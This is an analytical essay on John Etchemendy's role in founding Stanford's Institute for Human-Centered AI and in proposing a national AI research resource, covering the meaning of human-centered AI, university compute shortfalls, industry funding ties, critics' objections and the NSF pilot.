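# John Etchemendy on Human-Centered AI and a National AI Research Resource

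## Who is John Etchemendy, and what does he mean by human-centered AI?

John Etchemendy (born 1952) is an American logician and philosopher who served as provost of Stanford University from 2000 to 2017. In 2019 he co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he directed with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for more than six years. He and Li use "human-centered AI" to mean that people from many disciplines should help develop AI, that its success should be measured by its effect on people, and that its purpose is to improve the human condition. He and Li were also among the first to call for publicly funded computing power and data for AI researchers, an idea the US government later took up as the National AI Research Resource.

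Etchemendy has published much of his work on AI jointly with Li, so it is often hard to tell which of them holds a given view. The transcript of a 2024 interview with both of them shows who said what, including where they corrected each other. Peter Robinson conducted the interview for *Uncommon Knowledge*, a program of the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford.

### From logic to HAI

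Etchemendy studied philosophy at the University of Nevada, Reno, took his doctorate at Stanford and joined its philosophy department in the early 1980s. His best-known book, *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990), argues against the logician Alfred Tarski's standard account of when a conclusion follows logically from premises. On Tarski's account, it follows if no reinterpretation of the non-logical words (replacing "Socrates" with any other name, for example, or "mortal" with any other property) makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Etchemendy objected that this makes logic depend on what the world happens to contain, so the test can give wrong results, and that even its correct results do not explain why the premises guarantee the conclusion.

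He then moved into administration. He ran Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, chaired the philosophy department and in 2000 became provost, the university's chief academic officer under its president, John Hennessy. Stanford HAI's profile page, *John Etchemendy*, describes him as Stanford's longest-serving provost.

Etchemendy says HAI began with a conversation with Li, who lived next door to him or close to it. While he was still provost, she pointed out that he and Hennessy had started several institutes to bring technology into other parts of the university. She wanted one that did the reverse and brought philosophy, ethics and the social sciences into AI. He recalls her saying that "AI is too dangerous to leave it to the computer scientists alone." He was speaking from memory some seven years or more later, but Li was sitting beside him and did not object.

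He also credits Steve Denning, a long-time chair of Stanford's board of trustees, whose name is in the directors' titles. Etchemendy told the Hoover Institution that Denning expected AI to affect every department at the university and wanted an institute to make sure this happened in the right way. Li wanted other disciplines to influence AI, a somewhat different aim, and HAI took on both.

HAI opened in March 2019 with a symposium at which Bill Gates and the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, spoke. HIT Consultant (2019) reported that more than 200 faculty members from all seven of Stanford's schools were taking part, with plans to hire at least 20 more. Etchemendy and Li led the institute. HAI counts them as founders along with the computer scientist Christopher Manning and James Landay, a specialist in human-computer interaction who later joined them as a co-director.

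Etchemendy gave up the co-directorship of HAI between December 26, 2025 and May 4, 2026. HAI was calling Landay a co-director by the summer of 2024, though Stanford HAI's *Leadership*, from around February 2025, lists him as acting co-director alongside Li and Etchemendy. All three were co-directors that October. Etchemendy signed as co-director on December 26, when Stanford HAI (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on speeding up American science. On May 4, Stanford merged HAI with its data science initiative under the HAI name. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) describes Landay as "continuing" as sole director and Etchemendy as continuing as "a senior fellow and advisor". This wording suggests that Etchemendy stepped down before the merger, as does Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, which lists Landay as co-director in January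 2026 and as director by the start of April. Li became co-chair of the advisory council, with Hennessy, and an adviser on AI to Stanford's president.

### What the institute does

Much of HAI's work is funding other people's research. By the time of the merger, it had given out $60 million in grants and had a network of more than 400 scholars. It also publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI's technical progress, its economics and the laws governments pass about it.

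HAI also teaches lawmakers about AI, including through a Congressional Boot Camp. Etchemendy told Robinson that HAI's people travel to Washington and bring congressional staff to campus. He said the aim is for legislators to understand "what this technology is, what it can do, what it can't do." In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay highlighted that the visiting staff came from across the political spectrum. HAI has also asked the federal government, including the lawmakers it teaches, to fund university AI research.

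The program closest to Li's original proposal is Embedded EthiCS (the last two letters stand for computer science). As Etchemendy described it, the weekly problem set in an introductory computer science course has hard mathematical and programming questions, then ends with an ethical one. It presents a dilemma that the student might face while programming an AI system and asks them to discuss what they would do. He said in 2024 that virtually all the introductory courses had such components and that the effort was two or three years old. He said the program did not have to catch students' attention because the ethics comes with the homework, whereas students tend to take the path of least resistance and can easily avoid an optional ethics course.

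Etchemendy offered no evidence on whether the exercises change what students go on to build. He described his own freshman seminar on the philosophy of AI, where about half the students were in computer science or planned to be. He said every one of them called it the best course they had taken. This is a teacher's report on a small class that had chosen the subject, so it is better evidence that students want such courses than that the courses affect their later work.

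### What "human-centered" means

Li and Etchemendy jointly set out the idea in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (October 2019). The essay mostly argues for federal spending of about $120 billion over ten years, but it opens with the principles meant to guide that spending: AI should improve the human condition, and policy should rest on what they call the "shared American values of equality, opportunity and agency".

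They say computer scientists should work side by side with social scientists and with people from law, medicine, philosophy, history and several other fields. This collaboration should last from the first idea for a product through its release and wider use, so an ethics review just before launch would not be enough. They also want developers to resemble the people their systems affect, and note that women made up only 12% of machine learning researchers at the time. This is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which affects most of the world, than to a medical tool for one disease, whose affected population is fairly easy to describe.

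The idea that AI should assist people comes from Stanford HAI and is not spelled out in the 2019 essay. In a February 2025 press release, the institute stated its belief that AI should be "designed to augment, not replace, people." Etchemendy signed the opening letter of its 2024–25 annual report, which shares this aim and describes tools that work with people and make their jobs "better and more enjoyable" (Stanford HAI, 2025). In the interview, he spoke more loosely of keeping "the human and human values at the center" both when people develop the technology and when they apply it.

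On the question of whose values AI should reflect, Robinson put to Etchemendy a remark by Henry Kissinger that the modern world has no dominant philosophy for AI to fit into. Etchemendy answered that developers can take values into account without a dominant tradition. He said that for most ethical traditions the Golden Rule, treating others as you would wish them to treat you, is enough. I doubt that it would help a developer much. It guards against indifference, but it gives little help when the people affected want incompatible things, as an employer and a clerk may. The list of values has also changed. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), which Etchemendy wrote with Landay, Li and Manning, lists dignity, equity and the common good, and does not call them American.

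Landay's version starts from design. On the home page of Stanford HAI, Landay argues that AI tools can have side effects on people who never use them, so a designer has to work for the user, the community and the broader society all at once. For example, a navigation app might save its driver five minutes by sending traffic down a quiet street. The residents would be unhappy, but a designer who had tested the app only on drivers would never find out. Li and Etchemendy were chiefly concerned with who takes part in making a system, whereas Landay asks whose interests the makers must consider. A varied team can help with Landay's concern, since a team with a sociologist on it is more likely to think of the residents, but it can still build for the paying customer alone.

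Human-centered AI also differs from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Suppose a company wants software that picks job applicants like the ones it hired before. The software could do exactly what the company intended, but if the old hiring was biased, it would keep turning away good candidates because of their ethnicity, one of the harms that Li and Etchemendy list. Conversely, a team could consult everyone affected and still build a system that behaves in ways nobody asked for. Etchemendy touched on both problems when he said of military systems that people have to be vigilant about the uses they choose and about the systems "doing what we intend them to do". The second is the alignment problem, though he did not use the term.

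### What does it rule out?

Jobs are a fair test of the institute's slogan, which mentions replacing people, and Robinson pressed the point. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that about two thirds of jobs in the United States and Europe could be automated at least to some degree, and said it had taken him seconds to find. Etchemendy replied that searching for the study was once slow, and that a machine had now done it: "So part of your job has been automated." Li added that Robinson had also been empowered, and Etchemendy agreed. This is an easy case, because Robinson kept his job and could do more of it.

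Robinson's next example, a harder one, was television comedy, where a show used to employ perhaps seven writers. If AI can draft a passable sketch in 15 seconds, the show may need only a senior writer and one or two others to tidy up. Etchemendy compared this to farming, which once employed most Americans and now employs 2% or 3% of them, and asked whether anyone's life was worse for it. He accepted that there would be "fewer people in that line of work" and did not say that this would be a misuse of AI.

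The argument is reasonable about the long run, but it isn't much of an answer to the writers. People may be richer a century after a change even if those who lost their work never came out ahead. Li, to her credit, immediately added that such change is always painful and that nobody should ignore it. The exchange is also awkward for the definition of human-centered AI. "Augment, not replace" sounds like a rule against emptying the writers' room, but the same software augments the senior writer and replaces the other four or five, so whether it meets that rule depends on which writer you consider. Landay's version works better here because it at least includes the dismissed writers in the community a designer must consider, though it doesn't specify how much their loss should weigh against cheaper television.

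By the standard of the 2019 Stanford HAI essay, a studio would be wrong to bring in the software without consulting the writers or anyone who studies labor markets. Li and Etchemendy also wanted the gains from AI to be shared fairly, and they wanted public programs to retrain people who lose their jobs. But a studio that consulted everyone and then laid off the same writers would have broken no rule they laid down. This illustrates the main objection to human-centered AI, which is that the idea is too vague to forbid anything. Based on the writers' room case, I think the objection is largely right, at least if one wants a standard for stopping a particular product.

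Etchemendy may not want that. He describes human-centered AI as a vision to spread, and he told Robinson he hoped other universities would set up centers with a similar outlook, as a number already had. As a program for how universities should organize research and teaching, the idea is definite enough that one can check whether an institute follows it. Stanford HAI has also built it into at least one procedure, by making an Ethics and Society Review part of its grant program in 2021–22. The most recent round of its Hoffman-Yee grants, in November 2026, gave $3.5 million to seven interdisciplinary teams. HAI can hold applicants to a principle because it decides who gets its money, but none of this binds companies that build AI with their own funds.

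Stanford HAI seems to regard the definition as unfinished. When it announced the merger, seven years after its founding, it said Landay was "now working to define" what the term means in practice, by pressing researchers to consider the effects on users, communities and society from the start of a project through its maintenance. Measurement is part of the difficulty. In July 2026 Landay and four co-authors published a report on human-centered large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the summary on Landay's Stanford HAI page, developers still rely on technical performance scores, which are little help in judging whether the systems benefit the people who use them.

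## Why did he and Fei-Fei Li want public computing for university researchers?

Li and Etchemendy thought universities could no longer afford the computing power and data that advanced AI research needed, and that this would leave the research to a few rich companies. They made this case in two short texts they co-wrote five months apart. Etchemendy defended it at more length when Robinson interviewed them in 2024.

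### What they asked for

In their October 2019 essay for Stanford HAI, they asked the federal government to spend at least $120 billion over ten years. Research would get $7 billion a year, education $3 billion and entrepreneurs $2 billion. They labeled only the research figure as annual, but all three must be annual to total $120 billion, and VentureBeat reported them that way. Their annual research budget was about seven times the nearly $1 billion the government had just committed to AI research for 2020.

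The research money would pay for national and regional hubs at leading universities. The education budget was twice what the government then spent each year on science, technology and math teaching in schools. The money for entrepreneurs would fund early-stage work in fields such as farming, health care and clean energy. The plan described the National Research Cloud, which later became its best-known part, in one sentence.

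In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (March 2020), Etchemendy and Li asked for a task force from universities, government and industry to set up a national research cloud, which would let researchers use computers over the internet instead of owning them. It would give academics affordable compute, secure access to large government datasets and experts to help them use both. The post doesn't include a budget. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, which she wrote alone in late 2020, Li put the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years.

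HAI had also persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the president and Congress. Etchemendy and Li wrote in the post that they were holding the letter back while those leaders dealt with the pandemic. William Crumpler writes in *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a blog post for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the universities submitted the letter, so they may have sent it soon afterwards.

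### Why universities?

Etchemendy and Li argue that universities do long-range research that companies tend to neglect, and that research free of the profit motive benefits the public. In AI, such research now takes compute and data that universities lack, so Etchemendy and Li want the government to pay for both, as it has paid for other expensive science.

Etchemendy supported the claim about universities with the example of Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War and then pressed for public funding of science. He told the Hoover Institution that Bush convinced President Truman to set up the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and called this one of the greatest policy decisions the country had made. Bush published his case in 1945, and Truman vetoed one bill to create the NSF before signing another in 1950. In Etchemendy's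 account, companies are better at developing things that can become products within two or three years, while university scientists don't have to worry about when their work will make money. He thinks this arrangement helps explain why the United States leads in every field of technology.

The history of AI only partly supports him. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), an HAI policy brief that Li co-wrote and Etchemendy did not, credits academics with nearly all of the field's core technologies, including AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier from the University of Toronto. But Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. Google DeepMind also built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. The brief presents AlphaFold as a model of teamwork for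 universities.

Etchemendy said only that companies "tend to be better at development", so a few exceptions don't refute him, though they weaken the idea that fundamental AI research would end if universities stopped doing it. He could more safely claim that companies do such research when it suits them, and that nobody outside can make them continue it or publish the results.

### How far behind are universities?

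In 2020 Etchemendy and Li illustrated the cost of AI research with Meena, a Google chatbot that had taken nearly $1.5 million of computing to train. Etchemendy said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* that for someone at a college in Kansas or a similar state, "there's no way for you to do this research now."

Other models soon cost far more than Meena. Within months Li was citing a cost of $5 million to $10 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, and Klyman and colleagues put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at almost $200 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. That sum covers far more than one model, but it is also more than Li and Etchemendy wanted for all public AI research in a year.

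Universities have also nearly stopped producing leading models. Until 2014, they released more notable machine learning models than companies did. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87, universities one, and the two together another five. Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, using criteria such as record performance or many citations, so the count is a better measure of who builds large systems than of who does good research.

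Stanford's own AI cluster, Marlowe, has 248 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* calls it a $30 million supercomputer. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), or about 7,000 times as many as Marlowe has. OpenAI devoted roughly half of its compute that year to serving customers, so for research and training the ratio is closer to 3,500.

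### What could Marlowe train?

A simple formula shows what these numbers mean for a researcher:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Stanford HAI's *About Marlowe* lists the 248 chips but not their speed. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Utilization is the share of that rated speed that a real training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Marlowe can therefore do about 248 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4, or 9.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, operations per second.

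Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which Marlowe could complete in 37 days. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Newer models have probably passed it. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> for a 2026 model. The table also includes a cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the size of the national facility that Klyman and colleagues say Switzerland has built for its academics.

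| Training run | Operations | Marlowe (248 chips) | National cluster (10,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 37 days | 22 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 160 years | 4 years |
| 2026 model (informal estimate) | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 420 years | 10 years |

These times assume that one team has the whole machine, but Marlowe serves all seven of Stanford's schools. In September 2026, Stanford HAI set aside up to 192 of the chips for a single team for a week. On the same assumptions, 192 chips could do about a seventh of the computation needed to train GPT-3 in that time.

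In 2020, Li wrote that no American university had ready access to computing on the scale of GPT-3. Stanford now does, but the computing used in the largest known training run has grown about 1,600-fold since then.

The money they asked for was on the right scale to close the gap, though this was not obvious when training a chatbot cost $1.5 million. Leading models now train for 100 days or more, and finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, the machine would cost roughly $7.3 billion before electricity and staff, almost exactly one year of the research budget in the 2019 essay. But Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues,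 a machine built to match one year's largest run would have only a fifth of the compute needed to match the next year's.

### Which research needs it?

Etchemendy told Robinson that university scientists "can no longer play in the game" because computing is expensive and data is hard to get. That is true of building the most capable models, but most AI research has other aims. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues tested what academics could train on the hardware they had. They found that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, which is more than twice the total GPU time.

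*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found that they worried more about finding talent and data than about compute. Academics and industry researchers mostly gave similar answers. This is the best evidence against the premise that compute is the main constraint, although such a survey can miss researchers who years ago gave up on questions that needed a lot of compute and chose ones that needed less.

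*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) links the growing gap in computing power between universities and industry to a fall in the share of purely academic teams working on topics that need a lot of compute, especially the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. It warns that influential models will get less outside scrutiny as a result. The evidence from citations is less clear. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers on such models and found that those using more compute tended to collect more citations, but famous groups may attract both. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that more compute did not guarantee greater impact for papers at leading conferences on language processing.

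The most serious shortage may be among researchers who have far less computing power than Marlowe provides. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud computing. Even if all four GPUs were H100s, they would need six years to train GPT-3. Giving such a researcher 100 GPUs would make much more research possible, at a small fraction of what the government would have to spend on a machine that could rival OpenAI's.

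The proposal's case for sharing data has held up better than its case for compute. Etchemendy and Li wanted researchers to have privacy-protected access to records from Medicare, the military's health insurance and the Veterans Administration, which they thought could improve Americans' health and lower the cost of their care. They also suggested using government weather data to forecast crop yields and dangerous storms. The government already holds this data, so it could contribute something distinctive without outspending anyone. Sharing the data would also address a problem that worried Gelles and colleagues' respondents more than compute did.

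### Is university research independent of industry?

Etchemendy wants some people to explore AI "without being driven by the profit motive", and he hopes their discoveries will later have commercial uses. In the 2019 essay, he and Li complained that the companies with the most data and compute had incentives to pursue clicks over benefits to society. Li gave Robinson examples of what universities might produce instead, including cures for cancer, maps of the world's biodiversity and new forms of theater and music.

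But HAI itself takes money from those companies. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, a founding member pays $5 million a year and gets, among other things, a yearly fund of $1.155 million for research and other activities at Stanford "aligned with our members' AI and ML [machine learning] priorities". The brochure carries an endorsement from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who describes "participating Googlers" working with HAI. A brochure from Stanford HAI (2022) lists a cheaper membership that cost $1 million a year and came with $400,000 to spend.

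People from the industry have advised HAI from the start. Research Live's *Stanford University launches AI institute* lists Dean on HAI's first advisory council, along with Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer. The investor Reid Hoffman chaired the council. Li had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud until the year before the 2019 essay.

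Stanford's AI researchers had similar ties as individuals. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for any financial link to large technology companies, including grants and past employment. Among 11 Stanford computer scientists working on AI, it found links for nine and could not determine whether the other two had any. The test was broad, counting one old research award as much as a current salary, and it can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

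HAI does publish things its members may dislike. Its 2026 AI Index names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about some of their largest models. But companies can influence research without censoring it. Through the founding members' fund, a company can direct more than $1 million a year, less than a quarter of its fee, toward questions it cares about. Professors who want that money have a reason to study those questions.

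HAI's funding therefore weakens its claim to stand apart from industry, but it also supports the case for public money. If universities can't pay for expensive research and the government won't, companies are the obvious source of funding. Public funding would at least give researchers another choice, though it would bring its own pressures. Allen and Taufer point out that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may study what can get funded rather than what they consider most important.

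### Why should the government pay?

Etchemendy's main precedent is particle physics. He said a physicist's accelerator used to be a Van de Graaff generator, a machine that builds up a high voltage and could fit in an office. As experiments needed higher energies, universities could no longer afford the accelerators, so the federal government built them. He named the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), where Marlowe is now housed, as the first, then Fermilab near Chicago, and said that CERN, the European laboratory, came late. The pattern he describes is real, but he has the order wrong, since CERN dates from 1954 and SLAC's accelerator started up in 1966.

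The comparison with accelerators fails because companies are building AI clusters themselves. No company wanted a giant accelerator, since there was nothing to sell, so a government that built one gave its physicists the best machine available. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A public cluster would probably give academics a second-best machine, and taxpayers could fairly ask what it added to what Google was already paying for. Accelerators also last longer: SLAC still uses part of its 1960s machine to produce X-rays, while an AI cluster can fall far behind in two or three years.

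Li's comparison with biology, in the same conversation, works better. She noted that government and philanthropy had stepped in when sequencing genes and similar work became expensive. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project was racing a private company, Celera, to sequence human DNA. Celera restricted access to its data, so the public project gave taxpayers free access that the company wasn't offering.

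The equivalent in AI would be models whose inner workings and training anyone can study. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, according to HAI's AI Index, which leaves an obvious gap for public research to fill. However, a public AI project would have far less money than its competitors, unlike the Human Genome Project, which had far more than Celera.

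Robinson also objected that Stanford was asking for money for itself. He compared an article that Etchemendy and Li wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* with one by Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm, who had accused the Biden administration of serving "special interest rent seeking". Rent seeking means using political influence to get money without producing anything more. Robinson said that Stanford's professors earn well above the national average and that the university has an endowment of tens of billions of dollars, and he asked why its request wasn't rent seeking too.

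Etchemendy answered with the story of Bush and the NSF, then said that he and Li were not arguing for higher faculty salaries. He did not address the endowment. Stanford found $30 million for Marlowe, and other wealthy universities have made similar purchases. Klyman and colleagues report that Harvard bought 384 H100s and Princeton 300. No university could comfortably spend $7 billion on a single machine, but the wealthy ones can buy some computing power of their own.

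He had given a better answer four years earlier, when he talked about the college in Kansas. A shared national resource should do most for places that could never buy a system like Marlowe, and the promise in the 2020 post was to help "all colleges and universities". Kansas is among the states the NSF gives extra help because they win little federal research money. Allen and Taufer found that the median research university in those states spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in other states.

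It is less certain that such colleges would get much of the computing time. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities, Stanford's category, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the time. Researchers there tend to have staff who help write proposals and colleagues who already know how to use the machines. A public cloud that gave time to the strongest applications could easily favor the same universities, so Robinson's objection is harder to dismiss than Etchemendy suggests in his reply.

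## What became of the proposal for a national AI research resource?

The US government adopted the idea but has given it far less money than Li and Etchemendy asked for. Congress ordered a study in 2021. The NSF opened a pilot in 2024 and funded a center in September 2026 to run the resource for the long term. Congress has not passed the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR permanently in law. Etchemendy was most active at the start, as an advocate. Li helped plan the resource as a member of the government's task force, and HAI staff did much of the lobbying and design.

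### From a letter to a law

In their joint letter, the leaders of the 22 universities asked the White House science office to set up a bipartisan task force, ExecutiveGov reported. The request was shrewd because a task force would cost very little and would let supporters put off arguing about who would pay and who would own the machines.

In June 2020, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and House members from both parties introduced a bill to create the task force. Stanford and eight other universities endorsed the bill on June 30. Etchemendy called it "vital to American innovation" in a statement that MeriTalk published.

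Technology companies announced their support the same day. VentureBeat listed Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Google, IBM and Nvidia among more than 20 organizations behind the idea, along with nonprofits such as Mozilla. Some of these companies stood to gain. Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative* noted that the resource would probably run on commercial clouds, and that the task force would decide how to pay their owners.

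Stanford lobbied Congress for the bill, and Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, built a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups to support it. Congress added it to the annual defense bill. President Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 because, according to The Batch's *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI*, he wanted it to repeal the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, and the task force's members, including Li, were announced that June.

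### Stanford's blueprint

Meanwhile, a group at Stanford drew up its own design in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). HAI commissioned the paper, which drew on a policy course at Stanford Law School. Etchemendy reviewed the full draft and took part as a guest lecturer or interviewee, but he isn't a co-author.

Their main question was whether the government should build its own machines or buy time on commercial clouds. Etchemendy had already told *Science* in January 2021 that he opposed building them. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that opposed the plan, quote him as saying that something like a supercomputer center would be a "huge mistake" because "it would be obsolete within a few years". He thought the commercial providers were doing the innovation and spending heavily to keep their systems current.

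Ho and colleagues were more favorable to public machines. They pointed out that, on hardware costs alone, owning is cheaper than renting when demand is close to continuous. A renter, unlike an owner, doesn't pay for hours when the machine is idle. If renting a machine around the clock costs *k* times as much as owning it, owning is cheaper when the machine is busy more than 1/*k* of the time.

*Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, a November 2021 opinion article in The Hill by the same four authors, said that many universities had found commercial clouds three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems. If the cloud is three times as expensive, owning a machine is cheaper when it is busy more than 33% of the time. If the cloud is eight times as expensive, the threshold falls to 12.5%. A national machine with researchers waiting in line would easily exceed either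 threshold.

Etchemendy's worry about obsolescence is therefore weaker than it sounds. Even at the low end of that range, the government could replace a busy machine twice as often as planned and still pay less than it would in rent. Stanford itself later bought a machine, Marlowe. His case for renting was stronger on speed and convenience, because a government can rent machines long before it can build them and many researchers already know the commercial software. Ho and colleagues accepted both points. They recommended that the government start by subsidizing commercial cloud time while a pilot tested whether publicly owned machines could provide the same service in the long run.

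Under the proposal, the resource would have opened first to academics who can lead research grants, which covers most faculty at US colleges, and to students working with them. Researchers in every field that applies AI would have been eligible. Most would have received a basic allowance without a full application, and those who needed more would have gone through a short review. For people who needed only the basic allowance, this would have reduced the advantage that large research universities get from having more staff to write grant applications.

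Ho and colleagues proposed keeping the data next to the computers used to analyze it. Agencies are reluctant to share sensitive records partly because outsiders have no secure place to analyze them. The proposal would have researchers work inside a secure system, and part of the paper covers "virtual data safe rooms", where people can analyze records without taking copies away. Ho and colleagues also proposed subsidized computing for agencies that released valuable new datasets.

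The AI Now Institute and Data & Society thought the government should pause the project until it had solved the privacy problems. They argued that even anonymized data can put privacy at risk, and that methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person, worked much better in theory than in practice. A model trained in a safe room can also memorize some of the records, so somebody has to check it before it leaves the room. This is a good reason to start with weather data and leave Medicare records until later, but it doesn't justify delaying access to computers.

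### The task force's plan and the pilot

In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), Stanford HAI said that a large majority of the proposals in the task force's interim report "aligned very closely" with Stanford's white paper. This was unsurprising, since Li sat on the task force. HAI also advised against giving companies access when the resource opened.

In its final report in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. The NSF would oversee the resource, an outside organization would run it, and researchers could use a mix of public and commercial computers through a single website.

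Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. President Biden instead ordered the NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 and was meant to last two years. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* observed that, at its level of funding, the pilot could expand access to computing only by using existing GPUs. Some belonged to publicly funded supercomputer centers, and companies contributed others. Nvidia, for example, pledged $30 million in technology when the pilot began. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) also names OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, and the NSF now counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

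The NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it supported about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, over two and a half years. That is a respectable number for a program with so little money of its own. The NSF also says the pilot has demonstrated demand for a national resource, but its announcement doesn't include the most direct evidence, the number of requests refused.

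There is even less evidence about the pilot's results. The NSF says the pilot enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible", but it names no discovery and does not compare researchers who got computing time with applicants who didn't. Comparing applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed would be an inexpensive way to find out how much difference the computing made.

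The first 35 projects, which the NSF announced in May 2024, included studies of the safety and security of language models, as well as unrelated subjects such as mapping permafrost damage. The NAIRR's official goals also include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", where interpretability means working out how a model arrives at its outputs. The NSF did not say in these announcements what share of the computing went to such projects. Researchers can often study the internals of a small open model without training a large one, so a modest allocation can support a lot of this work.

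### Does the money go to the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society made the most thorough case against the NAIRR, in a submission to the task force in October 2021. They argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could build enough computing capacity in the short or medium term, so the government would have to license it from those companies. These payments would strengthen the companies' hold on AI, which the program was meant to loosen. The companies also own the software researchers use, which gives them influence over how research is done. The two institutes cited Etchemendy's remarks to *Science* as an open admission of this dependence.

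They also denied that more AI research is good in itself. Large models can discriminate against minorities and use a lot of energy, and a bigger research budget could worsen both problems. They wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, to federal agency experts on technology's social effects, and to forums where people harmed by AI systems could influence their design.

The team behind the white paper replied in The Hill that a few companies already dominated AI research, and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. New AI PhDs were by then twice as likely to go into industry as into universities, and a company can suppress research it dislikes. The team gave the example of Facebook, which had dismissed its own studies of Instagram's effects on teenage girls. With public computing, academics could at least audit the companies' systems.

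This is a good answer to the claim that the resource would make matters worse, but a weaker one to the claim about where the money would go. The authors wanted to begin by paying for commercial cloud time. In the white paper, they also disclosed ties to the likely beneficiaries. HAI received money and cloud computing from companies including AWS, Google and Microsoft, and Ho's lab had used cloud credits from some of the same firms. They said that no donor was involved in the paper.

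The objection about the kind of research is harder for HAI to answer, because HAI holds similar principles. Li and Etchemendy wanted historians, lawyers and social scientists to work beside computer scientists, but public computing mostly helps people whose research already looks like computer science. A historian who studies AI by interviewing warehouse workers can apply for time on a GPU cluster under the white paper's rules, but needs a salary and a travel budget.

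Critics on the free-market side, as the white paper describes them, thought the government should leave the job to private companies, which could give academics credits to spend on commercial clouds. The white paper answers with the example of government satellite images, which cost about $600 each until 2008. After the government made them free, researchers used them to study subjects such as poverty and urban sprawl, and the benefits came to an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The example strongly supports releasing public data, but it has little bearing on who should own the computers. The paper's figures on the cost of renting computers are the better reply to these critics.

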